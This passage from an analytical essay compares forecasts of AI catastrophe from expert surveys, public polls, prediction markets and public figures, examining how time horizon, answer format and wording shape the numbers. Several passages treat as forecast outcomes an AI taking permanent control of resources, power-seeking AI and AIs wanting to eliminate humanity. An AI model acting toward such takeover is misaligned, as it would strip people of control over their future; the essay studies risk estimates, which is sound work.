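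The survey also set no minimum duration for very low well-being, although it required an existential catastrophe that left survivors to last for a million years. This omission matters more over a thousand years than over 77. A terrible decade in the 2600s could count, even if humanity fully recovered. Such episodes might easily happen at some point in a millennium, so even a person who is optimistic about humanity's long-run future could give a high answer.

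Vagueness explains the sceptics' answers better than it explains the concerned group's. Concerned participants placed 35 of their 39 percentage points before 2100, so their thousand-year figure is mostly a forecast about this century and reflects whatever thought they had given to it. The sceptics placed more than four-fifths of theirs after 2100, a period for which they had few arguments about particular events.

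The groups' answers also overlapped less than the medians suggest. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all six outcomes, which was higher than the chance given by at least three-quarters of the concerned group. People with similar totals can also expect very different outcomes. For this century, the sceptics thought the most likely severe outcome was people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state, while the concerned group thought it was an AI deliberately killing everyone.

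The six outcomes also leave out a future that worries many people. The reader who questioned the displacement dates wrote that the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected. In most of the others, AI systems take permanent control of nearly all resources but leave many people alive. If the survivors were numerous and fairly content, such a takeover would not fit any of the six outcomes. Someone who considered it almost certain could therefore still give a low probability for the next thousand years.

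## Public polls, prediction markets and individual statements

The most widely quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe come from opinion polls, prediction markets and well-known individuals. Few of these sources estimate the same danger over more than one period. Those that do usually give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the wording of the question, the answer format and the choice of respondents can affect the figures far more than the period does.

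### Polls about two or more periods

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities. It uses answers that 2,444 US adults gave online in April 2023, adjusted to represent the population. Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. An estimated 9% of adults thought extinction was at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

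At least 13% of adults therefore gave a higher rating for the longer period. It is impossible to tell whether they raised it enough, because they answered in words rather than numbers. Someone who takes "slightly likely" to mean anything from 1% to 15% could give that answer for both periods and still believe the risk is ten times higher over the longer one. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

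In the same month, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how likely the human race was to end from any cause, apparently asking everyone about four periods: 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. Some 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% within a millennium. Adults under 30 were more than twice as likely as those over 65 to give that answer for the next decade (30% against 13%), but the age groups differed less on the longer periods.

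When YouGov asked about AI without giving a date, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. The longer period may not be the only reason this is higher than Rethink Priorities' 9% for 10 years and 22% for 50 years. "Somewhat likely" is probably easier to agree with than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely", and YouGov listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. Naming a cause seems to raise the share of people who call extinction likely. In the same poll, 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, but only 51% expected any cause to do so within a thousand years. Some of the 70% may have been thinking of even later centuries, but YouGov noticed a similar pattern in its questions about concern and attributed it to the conjunction fallacy.

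*Public opinion about existential risk* reports a July 2018 survey in which 395 American online workers estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. Each person answered for 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. The table also shows what the 100- and 500-year figures would be if the 50-year risk continued at a constant rate.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
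| Median at a constant hazard rate | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Mean at a constant hazard rate | 8% | 15% | 57% |
| Share who answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |

The medians rise faster than a constant rate implies, while the mean for 500 years is only about half what that rate implies. The mean depends heavily on a few very worried people, whose answers were already too high to rise much. The median depends on people who said 0% or 1%, for whom even a small increase is a large multiple. Someone could therefore use the same answers to argue either that the public overreacts to longer periods or that it underreacts.

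Because the order was random, participants' first answers could serve as separate evaluations, but the published averages combine all the answers. Many participants had little basis for their answers, and 49 volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

Answers can look different when people have to say when extinction will happen. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults how many years it would take for humans to die out. Only 3% said less than 100 years, and 25% chose a period of up to 1,000 years. That is half the share of Americans who later said extinction within 1,000 years was at least somewhat likely, although people can think an event is somewhat likely without expecting it.

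Newer polls have added figures with no time period. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 61% of whom thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. People who think this and also think it likely that AI will destroy humanity may fear a less capable AI, or may just agree that many things are "somewhat likely".

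### Answers in percentages or as "1 in X"

The answer format can change the public's estimates far more than the date plausibly could. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post from November 2025, describes a result the institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

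The second figure is 750,000 times smaller, although the date was the same. In the 2018 survey, extending the period from 50 years to 500 raised the median only 20-fold. One of the institute's researchers replied to the post, saying that the result reflects a particular difficulty in measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be treated as typical of changes in wording. That seems fair, but many people do give extinction by 2030 a very low probability.

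The same question can produce very different medians. *Public opinion about existential risk* cites studies from 2017 in which Spencer Greenberg twice asked more than 200 online workers about extinction within 50 years. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. Comparing a poll about 2050 with a different poll about 2100 therefore reveals almost nothing about the effect of the date. Comparing answers within one poll that uses the same format throughout is much more reliable.

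### Markets that differ only in their deadline

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post from about early 2025, collected several markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity. The prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. The two markets for 2030 were at 5% and 13%.

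The prices suggest a transition risk that ends by 2060 if the 5% market is used, but with the 13% market, all the risk through 2150 falls before 2030. The post interprets the similar prices for later dates as a sign that forecasters see little danger between 2060 and 2150, but traders may also have ignored the deadline.

Traders in prediction markets have little reason to price extinction correctly, because those who bet on it won't be alive to collect if they win, and those who bet against it can't collect until after the deadline. At a price of 13%, a "no" share costs 87 cents and pays $1 if humanity survives, a return of about 15%. That is almost 3% a year over five years, but only 0.2% a year over 75 years. Traders therefore have more reason to push down an excessive price for 2030 than one for 2100, which could make prices rise with the deadline even if nobody had thought about when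 the danger will come.

*The curve of AI death* concludes that such markets "trade more like opinion polls". A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* similarly calls them polls weighted by how much play money each person has. The 13% market for 2030, created by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, closes early to try to avoid this problem. Traders get their stakes back but keep any gain or loss from changes in the price. This rewards them for guessing what other traders will think. Yudkowsky's well-known pessimism may also have attracted people who share it.

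Market prices for survivable disasters can also fail to reflect the death toll in the question. *Probability of AI caused disaster* lists a 55% chance that AI kills at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance that it kills at least 10,000. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because killing at least 10,000 people also means killing at least 1,000. Each of these markets had fewer than 15 traders.

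A single market with several deadlines should be more consistent, because the probabilities of its answers have to add up to 100%. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* gives a 3% chance by 2030, 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. But the implied annual risk is about 4% in the late 2040s, under 1% from 2050 to 2075, and 3.5% after that. No obvious theory of AI predicts this dip, and the market has only eight traders, so the pattern is probably noise.

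Metaculus rewards forecasters for accuracy instead of having them trade shares, so nobody has to tie up money until 2100. In October 2025, its users gave a 2% chance of "yes" on the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024). On another question, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (Metaculus, 2022), the median forecast for when the last person would die was February 2046.

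By November the median date was July 2046, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2033 to 2084, according to a list of related questions beside one by will_aldred (2024). If about 80% of the danger before 2300 falls before 2100, a 2% probability by 2100 corresponds to roughly 0.6% by mid-2033 and 1.3% by mid-2046. This curve is plausible for a transition risk, but it combines different people's answers to questions with slightly different outcomes.

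Forecasts combined from separate questions can be badly inconsistent. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, but only a 2% chance that AI would cut the population below 5,000 before 2100. Both estimates can be right only if AGI has less than a 30% chance of arriving by 2095, yet *Probability of AI caused disaster* reports that forecasters on two sites gave it about a 50% chance by 2030. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* shows that the 7% estimate had fallen to 2% by October. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* suggests that such conflicts arise because different users answer each question.

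### A five-year forecast with a lower threshold

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning.

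The MIT panel defined catastrophe more broadly than LEAP, which helps explain why its experts seem far more worried. LEAP's median probability of an AI catastrophe reached 10% only for 2100, even assuming rapid progress. LEAP counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while the MIT panel counted any that caused at least one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This lower threshold roughly offset the effect of the MIT panel's period being some 70 years shorter.

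Press coverage made the two kinds of catastrophe harder to tell apart. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people, but a purely financial disaster would also have met the panel's definition. What counts as a financial disaster is also unclear. A reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster* asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would count as AI damage.

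The rating scale may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea how bad the harm would be might give each level 20%, which is the same as Axios' one in five.

Adding up the 18 risks would also be a mistake. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but it might be little more than 10% if one event, such as an AI-assisted attack, could count under many headings.

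### Similar figures from people with different beliefs

Several prominent estimates do specify a time period. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, as part of a one-in-six total for all causes. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, estimated in 2021 that power-seeking AI had about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to over 10% in 2022. Axios quoted Hinton's 10–20% without a time period, but when he gave that figure on BBC radio in December 2024, it covered roughly the next thirty years.

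The most recent group estimate comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The table compares these figures with Hubinger's and converts each to a constant yearly risk.

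| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Probability | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction from AI | About 30 years | 10–20% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | Over 10% | Over 0.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
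| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |

Hubinger and Ord give similar probabilities for periods that differ by a factor of ten. Different beliefs about when AI will arrive can easily explain this, though it would be reasonable to suspect scope insensitivity if one person had given both answers on the same day. In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord broke his 10% down into about a 50% chance that AI surpasses humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if AI does surpass humanity, we don't come through the transition in control of our future. Carlsmith's original 5% assumed a 65% chance that the relevant AI would be feasible by 2070, which implies a risk of about 8% if it is feasible by then. The median summit attendee gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033.

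When a statement was made matters as much as the period it covers. Ord wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Hubinger wrote in 2026, when AI could already do much of the work of AI researchers. Someone who expected advanced AI late in the century when asked in 2020, but in the early 2030s when asked in 2026, could consistently have given a 10% chance of AI catastrophe over the next hundred years in 2020 and over the next ten years in 2026.

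The list also includes only people whose figures attracted attention. Researchers who say 0.01% rarely make the news, and someone who privately believes 90% may hesitate to say so. If saying 10% makes a person sound worried but still reasonable, people may give that figure whatever period the question covers. Axios reports that inside AI companies a 10% estimate can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", in which case it may not refer to a particular period.

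Individual answers to the summit survey varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). The 2100 date limit can't easily explain this, because all respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. Those who expect AGI soon may think it leaves less time for safety work, or people who are more alarmed about AI in general may give both earlier dates and higher probabilities.

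An early-2020s survey of 75 AI risk researchers is a better guide to how specialists treat time, because the same people gave estimates for two periods. Their median probability of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% for all time and 5% for the next 50 years, and the means were 23% and 12%. The 50-year estimates were about half the all-time ones, so the researchers apparently took the time limit seriously and saw about as much danger after the next 50 years as within them. Part of the later danger may be slow, because the definition included futures in which humanity survives but permanently falls far short of its potential.

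### One person's estimates for several dates

Probabilities of AI catastrophe by several different dates, published by the same named person, are hard to find. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives dates for AI's development, but his probability of catastrophe is conditional on an event. He puts the chance of AGI, here meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge work, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

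Alexander then estimates how soon after AGI a "point of no return" might come, after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it comes within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 75% within 50. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity.

These three sets of figures are enough to estimate a curve. The results below assume that the delay doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and that probability is spread evenly between the stated dates.

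| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return reached | 19% | 41% | 56–100% | Up to 100% |
| Reached with an AI that wants to eliminate humanity | 4% | 8% | 11–20% | Up to 20% |

The range for 2100 is wide because Alexander doesn't say how the last quarter of the probability is spread, either for AGI's arrival or for the delay between AGI and the loss of control. The curve still rises for decades after the median date for AGI because that delay may be long.

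The curve shows when humanity loses the ability to prevent its elimination, so the deaths could come later. It also leaves out other bad outcomes. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed, for example under a regime with abhorrent values. Including those futures raises the total from 20% to 44%. If they follow the same timetable, the figure for 2050 rises from 8% to 18%. Keeping the narrower outcome but dropping the deadline would raise it by about as much, to 20%.
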